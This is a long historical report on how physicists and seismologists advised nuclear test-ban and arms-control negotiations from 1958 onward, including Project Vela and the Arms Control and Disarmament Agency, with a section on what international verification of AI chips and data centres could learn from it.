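# How scientists were trained for nuclear arms-control verification, and what AI verification could learn from it

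## Nuclear verification and the experts it depended on

Nuclear verification means judging from evidence whether a party is keeping an agreement about nuclear weapons, nuclear tests or nuclear material. Monitoring means collecting that evidence through sensors, satellites, inspections or records. Monitoring needs instruments and people who can run them, and verification also needs people who can tell a minister or an ambassador what a reading establishes and with how much certainty.

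From the late 1950s, when the nuclear powers began negotiating a ban on test explosions, governments, weapons laboratories, universities and scientists' organizations all helped train verification experts, many of them physicists. Advocates of verifiable international rules on AI now cite this history as a precedent.

### Bomb or earthquake?

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of setting off a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. Another American official put a tremor that day at about magnitude 2.75. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, according to Liang (2026) in the Arms Control Association article *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

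Roughly 100,000 earthquakes above magnitude 2.75 occur worldwide each year, according to a formula in *Identifying Seismic Events*, a chapter of a 1988 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Seismologists have to pick out a possible nuclear explosion from among them.

Depth is the simplest clue to whether a seismic event was an earthquake or a nuclear test. Many earthquakes start more than 10 km down. The deepest underground nuclear tests had been at about 2.5 km, and almost nobody has drilled a hole deeper than 10 km. Because depth estimates can be wrong, the chapter's rule was that an analyst needed high confidence that an event lay below 15 km before calling it an earthquake on depth alone.

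The two sources also move the ground differently. An explosion pushes outward on the walls of its cavity with about the same force in every direction, which sends out compressional waves, in which the ground moves back and forth along the line of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault. This produces mainly shear waves, in which the ground moves sideways, with compressional waves at only about a fifth of their level. An earthquake also involves a larger volume of rock than an explosion, and a larger source makes longer waves. To tell the two apart, an analyst can therefore compare the short waves that pass through the Earth's interior with the long ones that travel along its surface. When the United States set off the Long Shot test under Amchitka Island, Alaska, in October 1965, the interior waves measured magnitude 6.1. An earthquake that strong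 would normally have sent out surface waves of about 5.7. Long Shot's measured 3.9, about sixty times weaker on this logarithmic scale.

Telling explosions from earthquakes gets harder as events get smaller. The surface waves may be too faint to record, and there are many more natural tremors to rule out. Mining blasts also have to be ruled out, and a single large chemical blast produces a seismic record very similar to that of a small nuclear explosion. Theory also misled early researchers, who expected explosions to produce hardly any horizontal shear waves. In the early 1960s they found that some explosions produced strong ones. After that, seismologists gave little weight to a method until someone had tested it on records of real explosions and earthquakes. By 1988 they had written thousands of studies on the problem.

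The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide sensor network from Vienna, and its head, Robert Floyd, addressed the American claim about the 2020 tremor in a statement (CTBTO, 2026). The network had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart. Both were far below the size at which it can identify explosions, which is about 500 tonnes of TNT, or roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield according to an earlier CTBTO statement. Floyd wrote that nobody could confidently assess the cause from this data alone. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found compressional waves that were strong compared with the shear waves, as an explosion would produce. But an earthquake can look the same when the analyst has only one good station, and NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

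DiNanno also alleged that China had muffled the explosion by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies of Sciences report that decoupling can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of up to 70 in salt, but only 20 to 40 in rock. China's tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, so a 400-tonne test there might look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to get better at detecting decoupled tests, as The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reported.

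An on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit the place in question, might settle such a case. The test-ban treaty allows these inspections only after it enters into force, which has not happened.

Seismology cannot determine how much doubt a government should accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the powers signed a treaty later that year that left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors.

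### Safeguards and arms control

A test ban is a bargain between rivals, but much nuclear verification is of a different kind. Panda and McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, observe in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) that writers on AI who draw on nuclear examples tend to drift between the two.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards, which are checks inside a state, to make sure that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. Each state declares how much material it has and where, and the agency's inspectors then take measurements, check the layout of the plants and keep them under surveillance. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that safeguards were weakest at detecting what a state did not declare. Older safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close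 to a weapon despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system.

In arms control verification, states agree on a limit and a procedure for checking it, and each then judges whether the others are complying. Panda and McKeon stress how widely the procedures vary, from very intrusive inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to entirely remote sensors under the test ban. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, uses the slogan "trust but verify" for the American-Soviet treaties and "never trust, just verify" for the international inspectors.

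Safeguards and arms control verification share much of their equipment. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) lists radiation detection, remote sensing, surveillance and data analysis among the techniques common to both, so a specialist could move from one to the other. But a safeguards inspector works for an international agency and compares a state's records with what is in the plant, while an arms control analyst usually works for one of the parties and reports to a government that must decide whether to accuse the other.

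The main agreements run from 1963 to 2010, and Baker's review covers the methods behind most of them.

| Signed | Treaty | What it limited | What the checkers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space | Radioactive particles and sound waves, from a distance |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | The spread of nuclear weapons to states without them | Amounts and locations of nuclear material, through IAEA safeguards |
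| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | US and Soviet underground tests above 150 kilotons | Explosive yield, estimated mainly from seismic waves |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | US and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | Numbers, types and locations of missiles, by satellite and on-site inspection |
| 1991 | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) | US and Soviet long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Declared numbers and locations, by satellite and inspection; missile test flights, by radar |
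| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), not in force | All nuclear explosions | Seismic waves, sound in water and air, radioactive particles and gases |
| 2010 | New START, until February 2026 | US and Russian long-range forces | Missiles and bombers, and the absence of nuclear weapons on some of them |

The CTBT still needs nine ratifications to enter into force, though 307 of its planned 337 monitoring facilities already operate. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, records that New START expired without a successor and that the 2026 NPT review conference ended without an agreed document. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to verification have always been political, although technology has also set limits.

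### Where the experts worked

Government laboratories and agencies were one of three kinds of institution that supplied people for this work. In the United States, the National Academies report's list includes the departments of Energy, Defense and State, the intelligence agencies and the national laboratories, several of which also design weapons. Government research programmes such as Project Vela, the Pentagon's effort to detect nuclear tests, funded the science. The National Academies returned to the subject in *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2023) and found that the agencies' joint process for looking at long-term technical needs was largely informal.

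University centres, some built up with Ford Foundation grants, let scientists study policy without leaving research, and scientists' organizations gave them a voice outside government. Both kinds of institution still operate. The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) runs a training course on nuclear policy. The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the wartime bomb project helped found in 1945, published FAS (2026), a report on a meeting where experts discussed what the nuclear age can teach about AI.

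At their best, these institutions sought policy-literate physicists, who could do the technical analysis and also explain what it meant for a treaty clause or a policy choice. Such people often moved between institutions. Marvin Adams, whose biography appears in IGCC's *2025 PPNT Program Speakers* (2025), began as a graduate fellow at Los Alamos in 1984, worked as a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory until 1992, and then taught nuclear engineering at Texas A&M University while advising on national security. From 2022 to January 2025 he ran the US nuclear weapons programme. That post involved building and maintaining warheads, so his career is a better example of combining laboratory, university and government work than of treaty work.

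A technical adviser is a scientist or engineer attached to a negotiating delegation or to the officials who instruct it. An adviser may know one instrument very well but little treaty law, and a policy-literate physicist may never join a delegation. The job of technical adviser still exists. According to an Axios report relayed by Salem (2026), two US envoys consulted around 100 experts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in June 2026 before planned nuclear talks with Iran, and some of those experts had already travelled with them to earlier talks in Oman. The subjects included limits on uranium enrichment and a way to verify Iran's compliance.

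### What AI verification would check

Developers train and run large AI models on AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. They connect thousands of these chips in data centres, which are hard to hide because they need a great deal of power and cooling. AI compute verification means checking how another party uses its chips and data centres. The prover is the party making a claim about its own activity, and the verifier is the party checking it. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of such claims: that certain chips only run finished models and do no training, that the model running on them is a particular one that passed agreed tests, or that a training run is using agreed code and data. The paper is by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware and so has a commercial interest in the field.

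Some of the checking would rest on cryptography. A hash is a short string of digits that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, any change to the file gives a different one, and nobody can in practice construct a second file to match. A verifier who has the hash of an approved program can therefore recognise that program later. A digital signature shows who sent a message. The sender signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. In attestation, the chip calculates the hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with its own secret key. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one to learn what the chip is running without visiting it.

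But a signed statement covers only the chip that signed it. The owner may have tampered with that chip or may have other, undeclared chips, much as Iraq had facilities outside its safeguards declarations. Engineers are therefore working on further tools, such as the network tap, which records data passing between chips so that the verifier can compare it with what the prover declared. They also have to limit what the verifier learns, since one data centre may serve customers, researchers and the military at once.

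On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) counted over 1,200 signers the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) later put the total at 1,324. The signers asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development here means AI systems designing their successors. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted a coordinated slowdown to be possible, because a company or country that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.

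The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, noted in reply that the letter lacks specific justification for its claims, but still judged some preparation worthwhile. Its 23 recommendations include a fully verifiable data centre, a consortium to build verification tools, and testbeds (hardware set aside for building, attacking and improving those tools). None of the 23 headings is about training the people who would build and run them.

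The nuclear record makes it hard to judge how much the training programmes contributed, because nobody ran a controlled test of them. No foundation chose its physics fellows by lottery and then followed the careers of those it turned away. The Cold War also brought large research budgets and weapons laboratories that were hiring physicists anyway, and no one can now separate their effect from that of a fellowship or a summer course. The remaining evidence is mixed, and each kind has to be assessed separately. Negotiators' memoirs are good evidence of which questions needed a scientist in the room, but they were written only by people who were there. Budgets and programme files record what the money paid for, not whether the work would have happened without it. Head counts give the size of a field at some date but don't show where its members learned the job.

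## Negotiators' and advisers' own accounts of technical advice

Most of what we know about how scientists advised arms-control negotiators comes from the advisers themselves, the diplomats who worked beside them and the transcripts of their meetings. The richest records cover the test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) draws on the negotiating records and on interviews with most of the American scientists who took part, including the physicists Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, and Edward Teller, who opposed it. The book cites none of the interviews, so readers can't tell which of its judgments came from participants describing their own roles. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, relied on verbatim transcripts of the 1959 sessions, which participants could not revise in hindsight.

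### The Conference of Experts, 1958

In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides work out how to detect secret tests before diplomats negotiated a ban. Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political question, then agreed. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August.

James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories led the Western panel. The other Americans were Robert Bacher, a Caltech physicist, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory and fell ill during the talks. Britain sent John Cockcroft and William Penney, France sent Yves Rocard and Canada sent Ormond Solandt. About a dozen American advisers came too, among them Bethe, Harold Brown of the Livermore weapons laboratory and the seismologist Carl Romney. The US government wanted people with moderate views on a ban. The chairman of the Atomic Energy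 Commission, which ran the weapons programme, asked for Teller but accepted Lawrence after meeting resistance.

Yevgeni Fedorov, a geophysicist who had worked on Sputnik, led the Soviet panel. Its members included the Nobel laureate N. N. Semenov, the physicist Igor Tamm, several seismologists and Semen Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat. Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania also sent scientists. Tsarapkin never spoke in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he had a large say in the Eastern position. The Americans had three State Department advisers, all fairly junior. The department's officer in charge of disarmament affairs was 33.

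The American team had little more than five weeks to prepare. Several members spent part of that time learning one another's fields, because the work drew on acoustics, radio and radioactive fallout as well as seismology. Their data on underground tests came from one explosion, Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton shot in Nevada in September 1957 (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT). Investigators had needed more than two months to find radioactive material from it, even though they knew exactly where it had gone off.

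John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, treated the panel's work as purely scientific. "I do not anticipate that there will be any need for political guidance," he told reporters. So nobody told the panel how large a secret explosion the United States could accept missing, although the size of any monitoring network depended on that. One of the few political instructions was to ask for a "worldwide" system without naming mainland China, because the network had to cover the country but the United States did not recognise its government.

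Herbert Scoville, another adviser to the Western delegation, soon wrote his own account in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. He describes a Soviet proposal that gave theoretical distances at which listening posts could pick up the sound of an explosion. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 measurements from real tests and found that the true distances were much shorter. After some argument the Soviets accepted the Western text with minor changes.

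Scoville says the Soviets made three political concessions by accepting air sampling by aircraft, 15 to 20 monitoring posts on Soviet soil, and inspection of suspicious sites. He attributes these to sound Western technical work and a Soviet wish for agreement. But he was judging his own delegation, and Jacobson and Stein call the aircraft clause a compromise, under which each country would fly its own planes over its own territory, on routes set in advance, with foreign observers aboard.

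The West also compromised on the number of posts. Its scientists distinguished explosions from earthquakes by the ground's first motion, which is upward at every post after an explosion but usually downward at some posts after an earthquake. Brown, who was 29, and Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, designed a network using this method. It needed about 650 posts, because they required a clear first motion at five posts and aimed to identify 90 percent of one-kiloton underground explosions. Fedorov had proposed 100 to 110 posts, spaced for detecting sound waves. By Western calculations, his network would identify 5 percent of underground explosions at one kiloton, half at five kilotons and 90 percent at 20 kilotons. On 5 August Penney offered a third design, which used the Western method but raised the threshold to five kilotons.

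Fisk wanted to report all three designs to the governments, with the strengths and limits of each. Fedorov would accept a report with only one design. Fisk then tried hard to get Washington to say whether Penney's network was an acceptable risk. He got no answer, and on 11 August the two panels agreed on the network anyway.

The agreed network had 160 to 170 land posts, each with about 30 specialists, and about 10 ships. It had a good chance of identifying atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton. The working threshold for underground explosions was five kilotons. The network would correctly identify about 90 percent of earthquakes of that strength and leave 20 to 100 events a year in doubt. Inspectors could then visit the sites of those events.

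The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower proposed treaty talks and offered to stop testing for a year. Jacobson and Stein ask how happy anyone should have been with an international document that stated in fixed terms things about which there was so little data. The panel had also avoided the question of who would staff the posts. When Fedorov raised it, the Western scientists refused to discuss it because it was political. By February 1959 the diplomats were deadlocked over staffing, according to *Deadlock at Geneva*, a newspaper report of the time on Papers Past. The West wanted international crews, while the Soviet Union wanted local crews with four or five foreign supervisors at each post.

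### New data and the failed talks of 1959

In October 1958, just before testing stopped, the United States set off several more underground explosions in Nevada. On 5 January 1959 the chief American delegate, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that the results showed first motion was harder to pick out from background noise than the experts had thought. Many more earthquakes also seemed to match an explosion of a given size, and the network's real threshold looked closer to 20 kilotons than to five.

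Romney then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, with 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), seismologists knew by the early 1970s that the number of such earthquakes in those two countries was about zero. Romney's estimates of how many earthquakes there were, how faint an event the network could identify and how strong a signal an explosion gave had all made detection look harder than it was.

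Both sides sent scientists back to Geneva in November 1959 to examine the new data. In Barth's account, much of the argument was over two formulas that relate an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, to its seismic magnitude *M*. The Americans used *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*, and the Soviets used *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*. The formulas nearly agree at 20 kilotons, giving 4.95 and 5.07, but differ more at one kiloton, giving 3.65 and 4.2. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so the lower American figure meant that many more earthquakes would be at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans estimated 25,000 such earthquakes a year, and the Soviets' final report put the number at 3,000.

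The gap depended heavily on which readings each side kept. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to drop two Californian stations with low readings and all stations between 1,100 and 2,500 km from the explosion, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. Romney and the statistician John Tukey insisted on using all the readings. Later measurements support neither side fully. If the magnitude scales are comparable, a 1981 formula for Nevada gives a magnitude of 3.92 at one kiloton, about halfway between the two sides' figures. A 1992 formula for the main Soviet test site gives 4.45, higher than even the Soviet scientists had claimed, so a test there would have been easier to detect than either delegation thought.

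In 1959 the Americans Bethe and Albert Latter, Richard's brother, also presented calculations that setting off an explosion in a big enough cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. A year earlier, Bethe had given the conference a paper meant to prove that nobody could hide an explosion with this technique, called decoupling. Latter opposed a test ban, but Bethe wanted one, and his willingness to argue against his own political hopes is some evidence that the Americans believed what they said. Barth found nothing in the transcripts to suggest that the Soviets were insincere either. Yet on the disputed technical questions, every scientist's position matched his nationality.

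The group broke up without joint conclusions and returned its problems to the diplomats. The halt in testing lasted until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists technical uncertainty about verification, domestic pressure to test, and the contest for public opinion among the problems that troubled the talks.

### An adviser's work, step by step

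Advisers first had to turn political terms into something an instrument could measure. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning only the underground tests that it could police. Seismographs record the strength of a wave and don't directly measure a bomb's yield, so the proposal set the limit at seismic magnitude 4.75. By the Nevada figures then in use, that meant about 20 kilotons. Richards and Zavales show that it actually meant about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the later Soviet test site, where the rock carries the waves better, so the limit would have been four times stricter for the Soviet Union. The Soviets accepted the magnitude figure a month later, and it seems that neither side knew about this difference.

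American seismologists first estimated Rainier's magnitude at 4.25, plus or minus 0.4, and after the 1958 tests they lowered it to 4.06 with the same margin. The correction was well within that margin, which corresponds to a factor of about two and a half in yield on the American formula. Location estimates had errors too. In December 1961 the United States exploded a device called Gnome 1,200 feet down in a salt bed in New Mexico. Estimates from the seismic signals placed it 80 miles down, so anyone unaware of the test would have called it an earthquake. The estimated horizontal position was also so far off that the real site fell outside the area inspectors could have entered under the terms then being negotiated.

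Advisers abroad relied on colleagues at home. The Livermore scientists in Geneva kept in touch with Teller by cable and telephone throughout the 1958 conference, which gave a leading opponent of the ban a channel to the delegation that had left him out. After the 1958 tests, the White House set up a panel under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner, which suggested that each post use 100 seismometers instead of 10. The panel thought that setting off an explosion in a cavity would cut its apparent yield about tenfold, far less than Latter's factor of 300.

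Next the adviser had to help write rules that inspectors could follow. By April 1963 the Western delegations had a detailed procedure. Either nuclear side could pick a suspicious event on the other's territory within 60 days and send a team, supplying its leader and more than half of its technical staff. The team could search an ellipse of up to 500 square km, extending no more than 15 km from its centre, and had six weeks unless it needed to drill. Later treaties went much further. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) note in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that the inspection protocol of the 1991 START treaty ran to 74 pages. One of them, Nikolai Sokov, had worked on START for the Soviet and Russian foreign ministry.

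Advisers also had to brief ministers and legislators, and the records of this are discouraging. In April 1958 Bethe took a report on a test ban to the National Security Council. Half of its fifteen pages dealt with detection, but the council spent only about five minutes of a 45-minute discussion on it. A Senate subcommittee was more interested and gave him just over two hours. Jacobson and Stein observe that a scientist who would refuse to generalise from one explosion in his own laboratory might well give some answer when officials kept asking. They also doubt that ministers understood how shaky the answers were, because even a guess can be stated in precise-looking numbers.

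Nobody could have trained for this work in 1958, because the Conference of Experts was, according to Jacobson and Stein, the first time governments had given a group of scientists a negotiating task of its own. The participants learned on the job, and some kept doing the work. Brown was back in Geneva in 1959, defending the American seismographs against Soviet criticism. He later directed Livermore, joined the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and became secretary of defense. Romney was an adviser in 1958, was the main presenter of the American data in 1959 and testified before Congress in 1963. Michael May, another Livermore director, also sat on the SALT delegation, and Paul Robinson, from Los Alamos, led the American team at the nuclear testing talks of the late 1980s.

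These are people governments kept asking back. The records contain little about scientists who went once and proved unsuited to the work, so nobody can tell from them how many capable physicists a country needs to get one good adviser.

### Three inspections or seven

A diplomat recalled for ADST (2016), an oral history archive, that by 1962 the talks had moved to a new committee in Geneva with five Western members, five Eastern members and eight others. The main dispute was over how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. Jacobson and Stein, and a chronology in Time, record the offers.

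| When | Washington asked for | Moscow offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none from November |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3, from December |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |

Some of the American retreat was bargaining. Washington had lowered its demand from 20 on-site inspections to 17 and then 12, as Time's *Russia* reported, before it had better data. In 1962 Project Vela cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to 40. Seismologists would fail to identify only about 10 to 15 events of that size.

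These figures allow a rough check on the number seven. In 1960 American officials thought that inspecting 30 percent of unidentified events would be enough to deter cheating, which came to 20 visits. Thirty percent of 10 to 15 events is between three and five, so by the Americans' own rule the Soviet offer was close to sufficient. The rule does not carry over perfectly, because the 1960 proposal allowed underground tests below magnitude 4.75 and the 1963 ban would have covered them too, but the number seven still does not follow from the seismology.

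William Foster, who led the American side, argued that three inspections a year were too few. To keep deterring cheating, a country would have to hold back one or two until the end of the year, leaving only one for most of it. His argument is fair, but it supports five about as well as seven. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, thought five was enough, and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, was reportedly willing to accept six. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* confirms that the administration disagreed about the number. Daley is right that three and seven were political judgments, though Vela's data did narrow the range that officials were arguing about.

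Wiesner may also have made things worse. In late October 1962 he met Fedorov, an old acquaintance from scientists' conferences, and told him that if Moscow accepted a small number of inspections, Washington could probably lower its own figure. Soviet delegates later said he had mentioned two or three. Khrushchev also believed that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had told a Soviet minister that two to four would be enough. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev later said he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to offer three and felt betrayed when the Americans insisted on more. Western delegates denied the story about Dean but never the one about Wiesner. Jacobson and Stein accept that Wiesner meant no deception. All these versions come from men with a reason to blame someone else, and nobody has produced a shared record of the conversations.

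Neither leader could easily compromise. Senator Hubert Humphrey told other delegations in Geneva that the Senate would not ratify a treaty with only three inspections. Khrushchev feared that if he raised his offer again, his opponents at home and in China would say that the West would just ask for more. The West wanted to discuss first how large an area inspectors could search and how they would get there. The Soviets wanted to agree on the number of inspections first, and called discussing the other issues a delaying tactic. The Western concern was reasonable after Gnome, since a seismologist's error could send inspectors to the wrong place.

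In July 1963 the American negotiators went to Moscow and tried once more for a complete test ban. Frank Press, the only seismologist on the delegation, asked to meet Soviet seismologists and learned that they were all unavailable. Within days the negotiators settled for the partial ban, which had no verification clauses.

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a complete test ban as well as the US government had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the network proposed in 1958. The governments did not ban underground tests then, and over three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 of them.

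### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

In 1958 the State Department had no qualified scientists on its staff. Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, had relied on temporary groups of outside experts, and most of his own staff had left before he resigned that February. When the Conference of Experts succeeded, almost nobody was free to work out what the United States should do next, because many of the people responsible had been busy with the conference.

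In September 1961 the United States created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) to do this work permanently, and Foster became its director. In the summer of 1962 an interagency group considered four options, from standing firm to offering a ban that left out underground tests. ACDA estimated that a system of national seismic stations could detect explosions of one kiloton in granite, two in tuff (a rock made of volcanic ash) and 14 in loose sediment, but admitted that a country willing to risk being caught might get away with small tests. The group wrote two draft treaties, which went to Geneva on 27 August after other departments had commented and Kennedy had met his senior officials several times. The 1963 treaty was nearly identical to the second draft.

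That is a good result for an agency less than a year old, but ACDA depended on others for much of the science. The Pentagon paid for Vela, and a panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, assessed what could be detected under each draft treaty. ACDA had seen serious disadvantages in the partial ban that eventually passed.

By then the US government used its scientists differently. The 1959 talks had convinced officials that scientists could not stay out of politics in a political negotiation, and that forcing them into public disputes did harm. So the government settled its technical position at home, then sent well-known scientists to Geneva to explain the evidence informally to any delegation that wanted to listen.

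The State Department absorbed ACDA in 1999 and kept its own arms-control bureaus. The country lost an employer that worked only on arms control, and whose director could argue for a treaty before the president and Congress without also running the rest of foreign policy. It could still negotiate treaties, as the State Department showed by concluding New START in 2010.

Mayhew and colleagues worry more about the years without negotiations, because future negotiators may lack the skills they need when talks resume. Their Vienna research centre recently held three days of training for 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers, including a mock negotiation over how to verify nuclear warheads.

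## Government research programmes: Project Vela and the weapons laboratories

Both delegations in Geneva in 1959 based their arguments on seismology, a science that had received little funding. Before 1960 the field depended mainly on a handful of dedicated workers with small budgets, according to the National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation*. Jesuit colleges ran one of the few coordinated networks. Observatories could not keep accurate time until crystal clocks became available after the Second World War, and at the war's end most still lacked calibrated instruments. Seismologists could therefore seldom compare a wave's strength at different stations, which they would need to do to police a test ban.

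Over the next decade the US government paid to modernise seismology. Its weapons laboratories used what they knew about bombs to build detectors and, later, to teach courses for inspectors. The evidence is mostly budgets, equipment lists and course registers, which are harder to embellish than memoirs.

### The Berkner panel's advice

Berkner's group, officially the Panel on Seismic Improvement, met in Washington on 6 and 7 January 1959, just after Wadsworth had given Tsarapkin the disappointing Nevada results. Its twelve signers included Bethe, Press, Romney, Tukey and Hugo Benioff, a Caltech seismologist who designed instruments. The White House had asked them how to improve the Geneva network without adding manned posts. They considered thirteen ideas and recommended four.

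| Proposal | Expected gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse long surface waves | Identify at least 25 percent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion | The data came from instruments designed for other work |
| Put unmanned stations 170 km apart, between the manned posts | Record a clear first motion from a one-kiloton explosion at about nine stations | About 35 extra stations per post, each needing a visit every 30 to 60 days |
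| Use 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10 | Make signals 1.5 to 2.5 times clearer against the noise | Too little was known about the noise |
| Lower seismometers into holes several thousand feet deep | Detect small signals about ten times better | Nobody had yet solved the problem of running instruments at that depth |

Covering the world would have taken nearly 6,000 unmanned stations, 35 for each of the Geneva network's 160 to 170 land posts. The panel put the equipment for one station at $10,000 to $30,000, so equipping them all would have cost roughly $60 million to $170 million, excluding roads and helicopter pads. It suggested that the stations might be acceptable only in the most earthquake-prone areas, perhaps a fifth of the world's land.

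Two other pieces of advice mattered more in the end. The panel thought that seismology had received weaker support than many other sciences, and that vigorous research was certain to bring improvements nobody could yet predict. It also wanted to put new instruments in the world's existing seismic stations within a year, even if the United States had to do it alone. At the end of March it sent the White House another report, on fundamental research.

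Several of the signers worked at university laboratories that stood to gain from this advice. But they were right about surface waves, which became one of the most useful ways of telling explosions from earthquakes.

### What Vela paid for

The Department of Defense acted on the panel's report on 2 September 1959, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). The department gave the work to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), which it had created the year before in response to Sputnik. ARPA had only about 70 professional staff, so it usually passed its money to the armed services, which signed and supervised the contracts. Within weeks, ARPA had funded the Air Force to study test monitoring.

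Project Vela had three parts. Vela Uniform dealt with underground explosions. Vela Sierra used instruments on the ground to look for explosions in the air and in space, and Vela Hotel put detectors on satellites.

Vela Uniform began as a $10 million effort. Eisenhower announced a major expansion in May 1960, and the following January Bates reported in *Vela Uniform* that the programme was spending about $66 million a year, nearly a third of ARPA's budget. The National Research Council puts all spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million. That looks low beside Bates's figure, presumably because Vela Uniform also paid for things other than seismology, such as tunnelling and research on on-site inspection. The programme also set off seven nuclear explosions between 1963 and 1971, including Long Shot, so that seismologists could record shots of known size in different kinds of rock.

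### The worldwide network and the universities

The panel's request for new instruments led to the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey installed the same equipment at every station, and at its peak in the early 1970s the network had about 115 stations across most of the non-communist world, according to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network*. Its designers shaped the instruments' response to pick up surface waves from very small events.

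Standard equipment also dealt with a type of dispute that had wasted weeks in Geneva. In 1959 the Soviet expert Ivan Pasechnik tried to prove that Benioff's seismograph, the source of the new American data, distorted signals. Fedorov added that it did not match the specification both sides had agreed in 1958. Fisk replied that no existing seismograph matched it, including the Soviet ones. According to Barth, no Soviet scientist would defend the instrument and no American would criticise it. A shared network could not have made the delegates trust each other, but anyone comparing two of its stations could at least rule out a difference in equipment.

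The stations recorded every large earthquake as well as every large explosion, and seismologists anywhere could obtain copies of the records. They used them to work out which way the rock had slipped in earthquakes far out at sea, which provided some of the best evidence that the ocean floor spreads from mid-ocean ridges. While these discoveries were being made, a committee of seismologists under Jack Oliver, who had sat on the Berkner panel, wrote the National Research Council's *Responsibilities and Requirements of a Growing Science* (1969). The report credited Vela Uniform with a great increase in research programmes and with helping to build a "hard core" of excellent seismologists, but warned that Vela Uniform was already cutting its support for basic research.

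Barth estimates that the Department of Defense raised its funding of seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s and turned a small academic discipline into a joint enterprise of universities, industry and the military. The money certainly paid for students and posts, but it is a poor measure of how many, because instrument arrays took a large part of it. A seismologist trained on Vela money might also go on to look for oil or study earthquake damage. The 1969 committee listed oil and mineral exploration among the nation's main reasons for wanting a steady supply of new seismologists.

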